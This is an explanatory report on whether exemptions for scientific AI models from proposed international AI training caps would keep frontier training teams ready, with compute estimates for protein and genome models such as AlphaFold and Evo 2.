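# Exempting scientific AI models from a training cap, and whether the exemption sustains large-scale training teams

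## What would an exemption for scientific AI be, and why might it matter during a training pause?

In a treaty or law that limits AI training, an exemption for scientific AI is a clause that lets developers of scientific models train past the limit or skip part of the approval process that binds everyone else. Treaty drafts also call it a carve-out. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements under which governments would halt the most advanced AI development for years. A halt on every large model would also stop work on models that predict the shapes of proteins or forecast the weather, and an exemption would let that work continue. It might also leave a country with a workforce and data centres that could return to frontier training at short notice, because engineers who train large scientific models use the same kind of chips, and some of the same techniques, as engineers who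 train the most capable chatbots.

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts them. The developer feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for days or months. Post-training is further training of an already trained model, for example by rewarding it for good answers. The amount of computation in a run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip.

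A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They chose to limit computation because inspectors can check it, since AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues expect the same, and their draft also restricts some research.

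A cap on training FLOP is aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, but it applies whatever a run is for, so a large enough run on protein data would also exceed it. An exemption would protect runs that train scientific foundation models, which are large models trained mainly on scientific data, such as sequences, structures, weather records or simulations, and reusable for many tasks in their field. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Evo reads DNA sequences, estimates the effects of mutations and writes new sequences. GraphCast forecasts the world's weather up to ten days ahead from recent states of the atmosphere.

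The pace of AI development became a question for company heads and the United Nations in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

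Neither step is a treaty pause, and no company would lose a team in six weeks. But both men also gave the reason why any pause would probably leave room for science. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres named faster scientific discovery as part of AI's promise. Amodei, who began as a biologist, listed AI's "great benefits" among his reasons for rejecting a pause. An exemption would only partly answer that objection, because his hopes for medicine rest on AI in general, not just on specialised biological models.

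### Estimating the size of a training run

Whether scientific models need an exemption at all depends on how large their runs are. Many developers publish no FLOP total, so outsiders work it out, either from the model or from the machines. Starting from the model, the usual rule is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is one unit of training data, such as a fragment of a word or a letter of DNA. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP, which is the threshold for the ban proposed in MIRI's draft.

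The rule suits dense transformer-like models, in which every parameter handles every token. Many language models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. The estimate for these models has to count only the parameters in use, or it will be far too high. For some scientific models, the rule gives an estimate that is too low. AlphaFold has a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein and applies the same parameters across the whole table several times, so each parameter is used in far more than six operations per amino acid. GraphCast reuses its parameters at thousands of points around the globe, and it isn't obvious what would count as a token. Evo fits the rule better because it processes DNA letter by letter, much as a language model processes text.

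The alternative is to start from the machines, and this works for a model of any design:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, which peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation also perform about 10^24 FLOP. An inspector with access to the data centre can do this calculation without knowing anything about the model's design.

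Utilisation is usually the least reliable number in an estimate of training compute based on chips and hours. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university laboratories can afford to train, first estimated training times from FLOP counts and manufacturers' chip speeds. It warned that this method assumes 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and then measured the times directly. An outsider who makes the same assumption when calculating FLOP from chips and hours will get too high a total. If true utilisation is 40%, the estimate will be two and a half times the real figure. Peak speed can mislead too, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the outsider has to know which kind the developer used.

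A limit on chip-hours also has to specify which hours count. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) distinguishes the arithmetic a run performs, the chip time recorded in its logs, and the time chips were assigned to it. The recorded time includes communication between chips, which the arithmetic count leaves out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours used for the released version of a language model. The list excludes tests, retries and discarded runs, but its 4,977 hours for one stage cover the whole time the cluster was allocated, including startup and recovery from faults. The same table can therefore understate a project's total chip use and overstate the computation done in one stage.

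The parameter rule also omits any compute used outside the run in question. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses the rule to estimate the project's chip-hours, and adds that the true figure was larger because of various additional studies. A cap on single runs may reasonably exclude those studies, but an estimate of how busy a project keeps its chips and engineers has to include them.

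### Breakout time

The worry about a standing team is that it could shorten breakout time, which is the time a party would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to build the AI system that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI and proposes setting the limits of a pause by working backwards from the warning time governments need. Under this proposal, a skilled and well-funded team should be two to three years away from dangerous capabilities by the best estimate, so that the real figure is still at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

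Large-scale training first requires chips in a powered and networked data centre. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A party already running scientific projects on a suitable cluster doesn't have to wait for one to be built.

It also needs people with the relevant skills, and MIRI's summary of its draft puts their number at only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Their skill is partly practical know-how, held by individuals and teams, that documents do not fully convey, such as how to tell early that a run on many thousands of chips is going wrong and what to do about it.

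Breakout time also depends on methods, meaning algorithms, code and recipes for preparing data, and on any existing model that can serve as a starting point. Better methods or a stronger starting model reduce the computation needed to build the forbidden system, so they can substitute for chips. In the LessWrong author's rough illustration, a pause that permits a stronger starting model may have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. The same author notes that the comparison with uranium fails here, because a capable AI model helps engineers build the next one, whereas having half a bomb's worth of uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the other half.

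The last ingredient is the running time of the forbidden run itself, which follows from turning the hardware formula around:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, or nearly ten months on 10,000. If an unpractised team reached only 20% utilisation, both times would double. Skill therefore matters during the run as well as before it, but a larger cluster reduces the time lost to inexperience from most of a year to about a month.

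In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how such margins change during a pause. In Gan's example, two rival countries pause when one is six months behind, and each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and in the example the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates.

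Gan's model includes computing power, capability and safety knowledge but has no term for the engineers, so in effect it assumes that they are as good at frontier training after two idle years as they were at the start. If a pause scattered the teams, a secret project would start more slowly than the model implies, which would give the agreement more time. An exemption that kept the teams together would make Gan's assumption more accurate.

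### Two views of a ready team

If scientific training continues while frontier training is paused, it could keep teams and clusters ready to resume frontier training. That depends on whether the exempted runs are large enough to occupy many chips and engineers, and on how much of the skill carries over from one kind of model to the other. People who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether keeping teams and clusters ready is a good thing.

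Some see the exemption as a danger because it shortens breakout time. Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China manage AI development jointly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, highlights two risks of such a deal: one side could run a covert project, or the deal could break down. It describes breakdown as the larger and more neglected risk. A practised team could staff a secret run, and if the deal collapsed openly, the side with working teams would return to the frontier first. Each government would know this about the other while the deal still held, so both would have a reason to keep large "scientific" programmes whatever their scientific value.

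The opposite view starts from Finke's finding that most proposed limits are temporary. Plan A, in Gan's summary, has the two countries pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In one of the futures sketched in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), countries restrict the size of training runs to gain time to work on technical safety problems and for society to adapt. When the limits end, somebody has to train the next frontier model at a time when mistakes could do serious harm, and engineers who hadn't done a large training run for five years would be a poor choice.

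The strength of this second argument depends on how long the pause lasts. MIRI expects that its proposed halt could last for decades. By then most of today's engineers would have retired, and their skills would survive only if younger people had learned them through continuing work. Finke also records the view that certain levels of AI should never be built. On that view, there is no restart to prepare for, and a ready team is only a risk.

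## What do draft treaties and existing laws exempt?

No treaty in force caps AI training, so rules for an exemption exist only in drafts and in the narrower laws that some governments have passed. The MIRI draft of November 2025 names activities that could be exempt and the officials who could exempt them. Under the draft, a developer who wants to train a large scientific model would have to stay within a FLOP limit, satisfy two inspectors, use only approved techniques and avoid banned kinds of research. An exemption from the FLOP limit would not remove the other three requirements.

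### The limits in the MIRI draft

Developers may train any model below 10^22 FLOP, which the draft calls the Monitored Threshold, without reporting it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, their government must report the run in advance, supply the code and data, and wait for approval. The draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the upper limit slightly below the computation used to train strong models of August 2025, such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The lower limit is roughly what 16 H100s can do in a week, which a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed by accident. The same 16 chips would need two years to reach the upper limit. Sixteen H100-equivalents is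 also the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so any scientific project big enough to need an exemption would already be in a data centre open to inspectors.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. The draft counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, however extensive. Scher and colleagues had in mind the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

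Under this rule, a laboratory can use up to 10^23 FLOP to extend an existing genome model, but ten times as much to train a new one from scratch. The rule therefore encourages developers to start from scratch even when extending the existing model would take less computation.

The counting method may also burden scientific runs more than commercial ones. The draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Language model developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, but a model of a physical system may need 32-bit arithmetic for some of its work. Each 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, although the draft gives no conversion table.

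### Who could grant an exemption

Paragraph 4 of Article IV would let the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day, authorise carve-outs for medical technology, driverless cars, safety tests and anything else its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can let a training run exceed the Strict Threshold under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between the two thresholds.

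The list does not include science as such. A model that designs antibodies could probably pass as medical technology, but a weather or materials model would have to qualify under the catch-all phrase at the end. The paragraph has no test of what is safe, no limit on the size of an exempt run and no expiry date. It does not specify whether an exemption covers one run, one laboratory or a whole field.

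The Director-General answers to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. An exemption is quick to grant because the Director-General can decide without a vote. It is also insecure because Article III sets no deadline for a veto. A laboratory could plan a run of several months, reserve the chips and then lose its permission because two governments quarrelled about something else.

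The Director-General can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. A laboratory that relies on a presumption of approval for training just under 10^24 FLOP could suddenly be above the limit.

Even for runs between the thresholds, the presumption may help less than it appears to. Training cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, have approved it in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The presumption applies to the agency's approval, and the draft does not make clear whether it also binds the two inspectors, who represent their governments.

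### Techniques, clusters and research

Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on a Whitelist that the agency maintains, even in exempt runs. This could cause problems for scientific models, which often have unusual designs. Officials who draw up the list with language models in mind might leave off a component like AlphaFold's table of amino-acid pairs. A laboratory with a new technique would have to persuade the agency to add it before training at scale.

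This restriction affects which skills standing teams would maintain. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to treat a novel method in a medium-sized run as evidence that someone has done forbidden research. A scientific team under the Whitelist would therefore keep practicing how to run large jobs, such as finding faults and keeping thousands of chips busy, but would get little practice in inventing better training methods. Its knowledge of methods would change little after the pause began.

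By contrast, Article VII lets the agency slow the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections can still serve chatbots but cannot easily train one. An exempt scientific run would need the fast connections restored. Each exemption for a large run thus preserves a cluster that its owner could use for frontier training, at a time when the agency might be slowing most others.

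Article VIII restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computation needed to build it, along with research on decentralised training and better AI chips. Paragraph 2 permits and encourages research on specific applications, provided the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

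This paragraph is the draft's clearest statement in favour of science, but it doesn't lift the cap. A climate group free to study its subject could still need a carve-out under Article IV to train a model above 10^24 FLOP. A group could also fail to meet the condition by accident. Suppose engineers working on a protein model find an optimiser (the procedure that sets how far each parameter shifts) that halves the compute needed for training. If it works equally well on language models, they have made a discovery about general AI while doing permitted research. The draft provides for such accidents by requiring each country to set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries.

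It also allows the United States and China to place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A scientific laboratory staffed by former frontier engineers would be an obvious candidate. The auditors could not stop those engineers from keeping their skills, but they would be more likely to notice if the engineers began using those skills for something other than science.

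### How the draft changed

An earlier version of the agreement accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. That version has the same FLOP limits as the later draft, but its articles on training (Article IV) and research (Article VIII) differ in ways that matter for science.

| Rule | Book version | November 2025 draft |
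|---|---|---|
| Granting an exemption | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, for activities the Director-General considers safe | Agency decides, for activities the Director-General considers safe; any Council member can veto |
| Approving runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 30 days without an answer counts as approval, though the agency can extend the period | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
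| Techniques above 10^22 FLOP | No approved list | Only techniques on the Whitelist |
| Information about declared runs | Agency keeps it private unless it finds a violation | Agency shares it with the United States and China |
| Research on specific applications | No clause | Permitted and encouraged |

The change in voting matters more in a larger Council. With two members, a two-thirds vote needs both, so either could block an exemption under both versions. The only difference is that under the later draft, a member who does nothing has in effect agreed. With nine members, the book version would let six grant an exemption over the objections of the other three, while the later draft would let any one member stop it. A larger Council would therefore make scientific exemptions harder to get under the later draft, especially if one member suspected that another's climate programme was cover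 for something else.

For ordinary scientific runs below the cap, the book version is easier to comply with than the later draft. A laboratory files its code and a FLOP estimate, gives the agency supervised access to its data, and can start after a month if it hears nothing. The agency can extend the month as often as it likes, but the government concerned can appeal against excessive delay. Under the later draft, a laboratory that hears nothing must keep waiting. A drug company may also object to the new rule on sharing information, since its training data could include unpublished compounds or patients' records. Scher and colleagues provide for logged and supervised access to such data and forbid inspectors to take any of it away.

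The book version restricts research much more strictly than the later draft. It covers any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency, whereas the later draft requires the improvement to be large. It also covers training methods optimised for consumer hardware, which a university department without a large cluster might want to develop. It has no clause for specific applications, so a materials scientist who sped up training by a few per cent could be doing restricted research if the same method worked on frontier models.

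The changes give scientists more freedom in what they study but less in how they train models. This is a sensible trade if the concern is breakout time, because a published protein structure would barely help a secret frontier project, while a large training run with unapproved methods could help one a lot.

### Proposals that do not sort by field

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap sets limits of 10^24 and 10^21 FLOP, with no exemptions for medicine, climate or any other field. The lower limit is a tenth of MIRI's Monitored Threshold, so the draft affects much smaller projects than MIRI's does. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in less than a day.

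If the cap applies to every kind of model, nobody has to decide whether a model is scientific. Inspectors count operations, and a government gains nothing by relabelling a frontier project as biology. But if a scientific developer had a good reason to exceed the cap, the parties would have to raise it for all models, including chatbots, or reopen the treaty.

Whoever sets the cap would probably be under pressure to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP in two years. Scientific runs would have to shrink too, even if their own methods had not improved.

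Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the line according to a system's properties. He worries about AI that is highly intelligent, highly general and highly autonomous at once. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "Tool AI" and wants developers to keep building them. His proposal combines a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, with strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so their developers would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

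A system can return to ordinary liability, under which an injured person has to show fault, if it is narrow (limited to a fixed range of tasks), weaker than human experts at its tasks, or trained well below the cap. AlphaFold would qualify as narrow, even though it predicts protein structures better than people can. This relief does not itself lift the cap, but it would make large scientific models cheaper to insure and so encourage developers to keep training them. An exemption from the cap would hardly matter to science, because the cap is so high, at 10^27 FLOP.

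### Proposals that divide up a company's computation

In the Plan A scenario, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement before serious domestic regulation begins. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with American companies instead. One option is a temporary pause in which companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This would stop all training inside those companies, including training of scientific models.

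A milder option would require a company to devote, for example, 70% of its computation to outside customers and 25% to safety research, most of which it would have to publish, leaving 5% for improving AI capabilities. A protein model in training is neither a service to customers nor safety research, so it would have to compete with the company's main business for that 5%. Few executives would give up frontier experiments for it. This scheme would therefore restrict science inside frontier companies more than a FLOP cap, which would not affect a small protein run.

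These rules apply only to frontier AI companies, so a university or a biotechnology firm could carry on as before. In effect, the scheme exempts certain developers rather than certain fields. This avoids arguments about what counts as science, but gives frontier companies a reason to move their scientific teams into separate firms, along with engineers who could later return.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" computation, and publish each category's share after an outside audit. The plan would then limit the capabilities share. In a post about the same plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI,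 by about a year. They would use that year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

Whether scientific training counts as capabilities computation depends on how one reads the plan's definition, which covers anything with a positive effect on capabilities, including "training more capable AIs". Taken literally, that includes training a protein model that is more capable than the last one. But the plan also has a category for research with minimal effects on capabilities, and a protein model that has no influence on the company's general models would fit there. Dean and Larsen devote their Supplement C to this boundary and concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Their working standard is that a company must not be able to use non-capabilities computation in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

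By that standard, an ordinary training run on protein data would probably count as non-capabilities work, but a run that used protein data to test a new training method for language models would not. It is less clear how the standard applies to the experience engineers gain. A long scientific run might benefit frontier models only by giving a team three months of practice running ten thousand chips. The logs would not show that benefit, because they record only chips, code and data.

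The slowdown would also leave more room for such runs. In the plan's example, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of a company's computation before the slowdown and 11% after it. Companies with idle researchers and spare chips could use the added share for science.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out useful capabilities work. They still exclude "narrow product development", which might cover a specialised model for drug companies. They would drop this exclusion and one other if auditors found the definition too hard to apply. A scientific programme that relied on this exclusion would therefore be among the first to lose its exemption if companies abused the exclusion.

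Audits would give some protection against abuse. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, should describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, which an auditor would pick at random in proportion to the computation they use. If a project used a tenth of that computation, 30 independent draws would pick it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A project that used 2% would appear in about 45% of disclosures, so it would probably be picked within a month or two. The method is therefore better at catching one large disguised project than many small ones.

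A training cap works only on chips that auditors know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computation. An exemption that let scientific clusters opt out of reporting would create that opportunity, but one that lifted the cap and still required them to report would not.

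A similar proposal from IFP, an American think tank, covers talent as well as computation. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the proposal would encourage companies to shift both towards running models and developing new applications. Scientific models are an obvious use for both. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to deliberately keeping frontier engineers employed, although its stated aim is to spread the benefits of AI more quickly, not to prepare for a later restart.

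### The European Union's two exits

Existing laws impose duties on developers but do not ban training runs, so their exemptions matter less than exemptions from a training cap would. The exemptions still show how legislators have tried to separate scientific models from general ones.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. It adds heavier obligations for the most capable of these models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

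Both conditions have to hold, so a weather model like GraphCast, which doesn't generate language, falls outside at any size. Evo is a less clear case because it generates DNA sequences much as a chatbot generates sentences, but a DNA sequence is presumably not language in the sense the Commission meant. If Evo's developers added the ability to explain a mutation in English, it would generate language too. The test is only indicative, and a large model that produces text for one narrow task can still fall outside.

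The Act also leaves out models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption has no upper limit on computation, and a laboratory doesn't have to apply for it. Because of the word "solely", a research model would lose the exemption if a hospital used it to diagnose patients, and a general chatbot does not qualify just because chemists find it helpful.

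Letting developers classify their own models is reasonable when the worst result of a mistake is a late filing. During a pause, a training run wrongly classified as exempt could produce a forbidden model before any regulator had reviewed the classification. A treaty that borrowed the European wording would need someone to check the classification before training began.

### Why American rules were stricter on biology

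President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for general AI. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The reports had to include the results of safety tests, but the order did not forbid any training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

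The concern behind the lower line was misuse. A model that has learned which changes to a protein preserve its function could help a vaccine designer, but it could also help someone look for changes that make a virus spread more easily or escape existing immunity. It might suggest a version of a known toxin that still works but no longer resembles the sequences DNA-synthesis companies screen for. The user would still need laboratory skills and equipment, but the model would reduce trial and error.

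A compute threshold set for chatbots would miss dangerous biological models. A biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size because all its training goes into one subject. *Beyond Compute* notes that biological design tools such as AlphaFold use far less computation than advanced language models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, warns that more capable AI models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed, which is a reason to watch the largest runs as well.

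The order's wording left a gap because its provision on biological models covered only those trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer who mixed the same sequences into a larger body of text could fall under the general threshold of 10^26 instead. The general threshold also applied to weather and materials models.

MIRI's draft has no equivalent of the biology line. It defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially raise the risk of superintelligence, and a specialised virus model may not raise that risk at all. The Director-General could still refuse to call the model safe, since Article IV does not define "safe", but the paragraph on exemptions does not require anyone to consider biological weapons. Medical technology is one of its three examples of work that might deserve an exemption.

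Few developers have filled this gap themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reported in 2025 that only about 3% of the 375 biological models it surveyed had any safeguards. One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo's developers did with the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. If a treaty lifted the cap for medical models without a separate rule on safeguards, it would benefit developers in a field where almost nobody has adopted them.

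## How much computation do protein and genome models take to train?

The largest biological training run with published details used about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over twice the cap in MIRI's draft. It produced the genome model Evo 2, which Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, released with the chip company NVIDIA in February 2025. The 2024 version of the better-known AlphaFold took about 40 times less computation to train than Evo 2, and the 2021 version took about 750 times less. Whether a cap would affect a biological model therefore depends heavily on the kind of model, especially on what it learns from.

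### Learning from structures and learning from sequences

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are structure predictors, which learn from examples with known answers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Biologists had measured these structures with slow laboratory methods, such as passing X-rays through protein crystals. The archive held fewer than 200,000 structures at the time, so DeepMind also trained the model on its own predictions of about 350,000 more.

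Sequence language models, such as ESM3, xTrimoPGLM and ProGen3 for proteins and Evo 2 for DNA, can learn without answers measured in experiments. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes a method in which the developer hides some of the amino acids in a protein sequence and trains the model to fill them in. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead. In both cases the sequence itself contains the right answer, so developers can use any recorded sequence. Evolution mostly keeps mutations that let a protein go on working, so which amino acids occur together depends on the protein's shape and function. A model that predicts them well has to learn some of that relationship.

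Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as the top specialised models, a group that includes AlphaFold. The supply of data explains much of this difference. EvolutionaryScale trained its ESM Cambrian (ESMC) models on about 2.5 billion clusters of similar protein sequences, over ten thousand times the number of structures available to DeepMind. With that much data, developers can keep training a larger model on new examples, while developers of structure predictors soon have to reuse old ones. They also have good reason to expect that more computation will produce a better model. EvolutionaryScale found that its models' internal representations revealed which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein, and that they did so steadily better as training computation increased, up to the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters.

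The two kinds of model also differ in where they get information about evolution. For each protein, AlphaFold 3 uses an alignment of related sequences that software has found by searching a database, according to *biological molecules as language*. A language model that works from a single sequence has to store the equivalent information in its parameters, which takes a larger model and more training. Faster predictions partly offset the extra training. ESMFold2, a 2026 structure predictor that contains a language model, runs about ten times faster without an alignment, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*.

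Estimating computation from parameter counts would make this difference look much larger. AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, about 1/430 as many as Evo 2, but it uses each one many times. During training it processed roughly 3 billion amino acids, for which the parameter rule gives less than 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The chips performed about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, over a thousand times as much. A treaty that used parameter counts to measure computation would badly underestimate the computation used to train models like this one.

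### What developers have published

The table below compares the main models. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, estimates the training FLOP for Evo 2 and lists estimates for Evo 1, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM. EvolutionaryScale published the figure for ESMC. The AlphaFold totals are calculated from the chips and training times that DeepMind reported, assuming 40% utilisation. The totals for ProGen3 and EDEN, a genome model from 2026, use the parameter rule. Every total is an estimate, and a dash marks a missing figure.

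| Model | Parameters | Training data | Chips and duration | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 93 million | Protein Data Bank, plus about 350,000 predicted structures | 128 TPU v3 cores, about 11 days | 3 × 10^21 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | About 370 million, from a reimplementation | Measured structures of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, plus predicted structures | 256 A100s, about 20 days | 5.5 × 10^22 |
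| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens of protein sequence | 768 A100s, about 163 days | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 (2024) | 98 billion | 771 billion distinct tokens of protein sequence, structure and function | – | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| ProGen3 (2025) | 46 billion, about a quarter in use for each token | 1.5 trillion tokens of protein sequence | – | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| ESMC, the language model in ESMFold2 (2026) | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion tokens of protein sequence | – | 2.4 × 10^23 |
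| Evo 1 (2024) | 7 billion | 300 billion letters of DNA | 64 GPUs for two weeks, then 128 for two weeks | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | Over 2,000 H100s, "several months" | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| EDEN (2026) | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion letters of DNA | 1,008 H100s | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Only ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and each took less than 3 × 10^24. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat AlphaFold 2's training in about two hours and AlphaFold 3's in less than two days, but would need about a month for ESM3.

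Training computation depends on how many tokens the model processes, including repeats. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and its dataset contains 771 billion tokens, counting each token once. Multiplying 6 by these two figures gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the published total. That total implies that the model processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, so it went through the data more than twice on average. If a developer told inspectors only the size of the dataset, this run would appear to be under the cap.

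ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Profluent. Counting all 46 billion of its parameters for every token would give about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost four times the estimate in the table.

In *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, Marrogi and McCarty write that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much computation to train as AlphaFold, but they don't specify which version of AlphaFold. This implies about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold, which is between the estimates for its two versions and so roughly consistent with them. They also write that Evo 2 took about twice as much computation as ESM3, which agrees with the table.

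### Evo 2's training run, step by step

Evo 2 is a good test of these methods because its developers released the code and data and described the training in detail. Brixi and colleagues list 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens. The parameter rule gives:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Rounding the model to 40 billion parameters gives about 2.2 × 10^24.

The number of training tokens is slightly uncertain. Brixi and colleagues report 8.7 trillion for the main training phase, but the two stages they list for it, 6.6 trillion and 1.1 trillion, add up to only 7.7 trillion. Batch size multiplied by the number of steps also gives 8.7 trillion, so one of the stage figures is probably a trillion too low. A later phase on long sequences added 600 billion, for a total of 9.3 trillion. If the stage figures were right, the training compute would fall to about 2.0 ×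 10^24 FLOP, still twice MIRI's cap. The final paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the data to 9 trillion base pairs.

To turn FLOP into time, suppose that the developers used 2,048 H100s, the number in their published speed tests. At 990 trillion operations per second each and 40% utilisation:

2.25 × 10^24 ÷ (2,048 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or about 32 days

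But Arc Institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), describes training for "several months" on over 2,000 H100s. If training took 90 days, the chips averaged only about 14% utilisation. At 40%, they could have performed about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, nearly three times the reported total.

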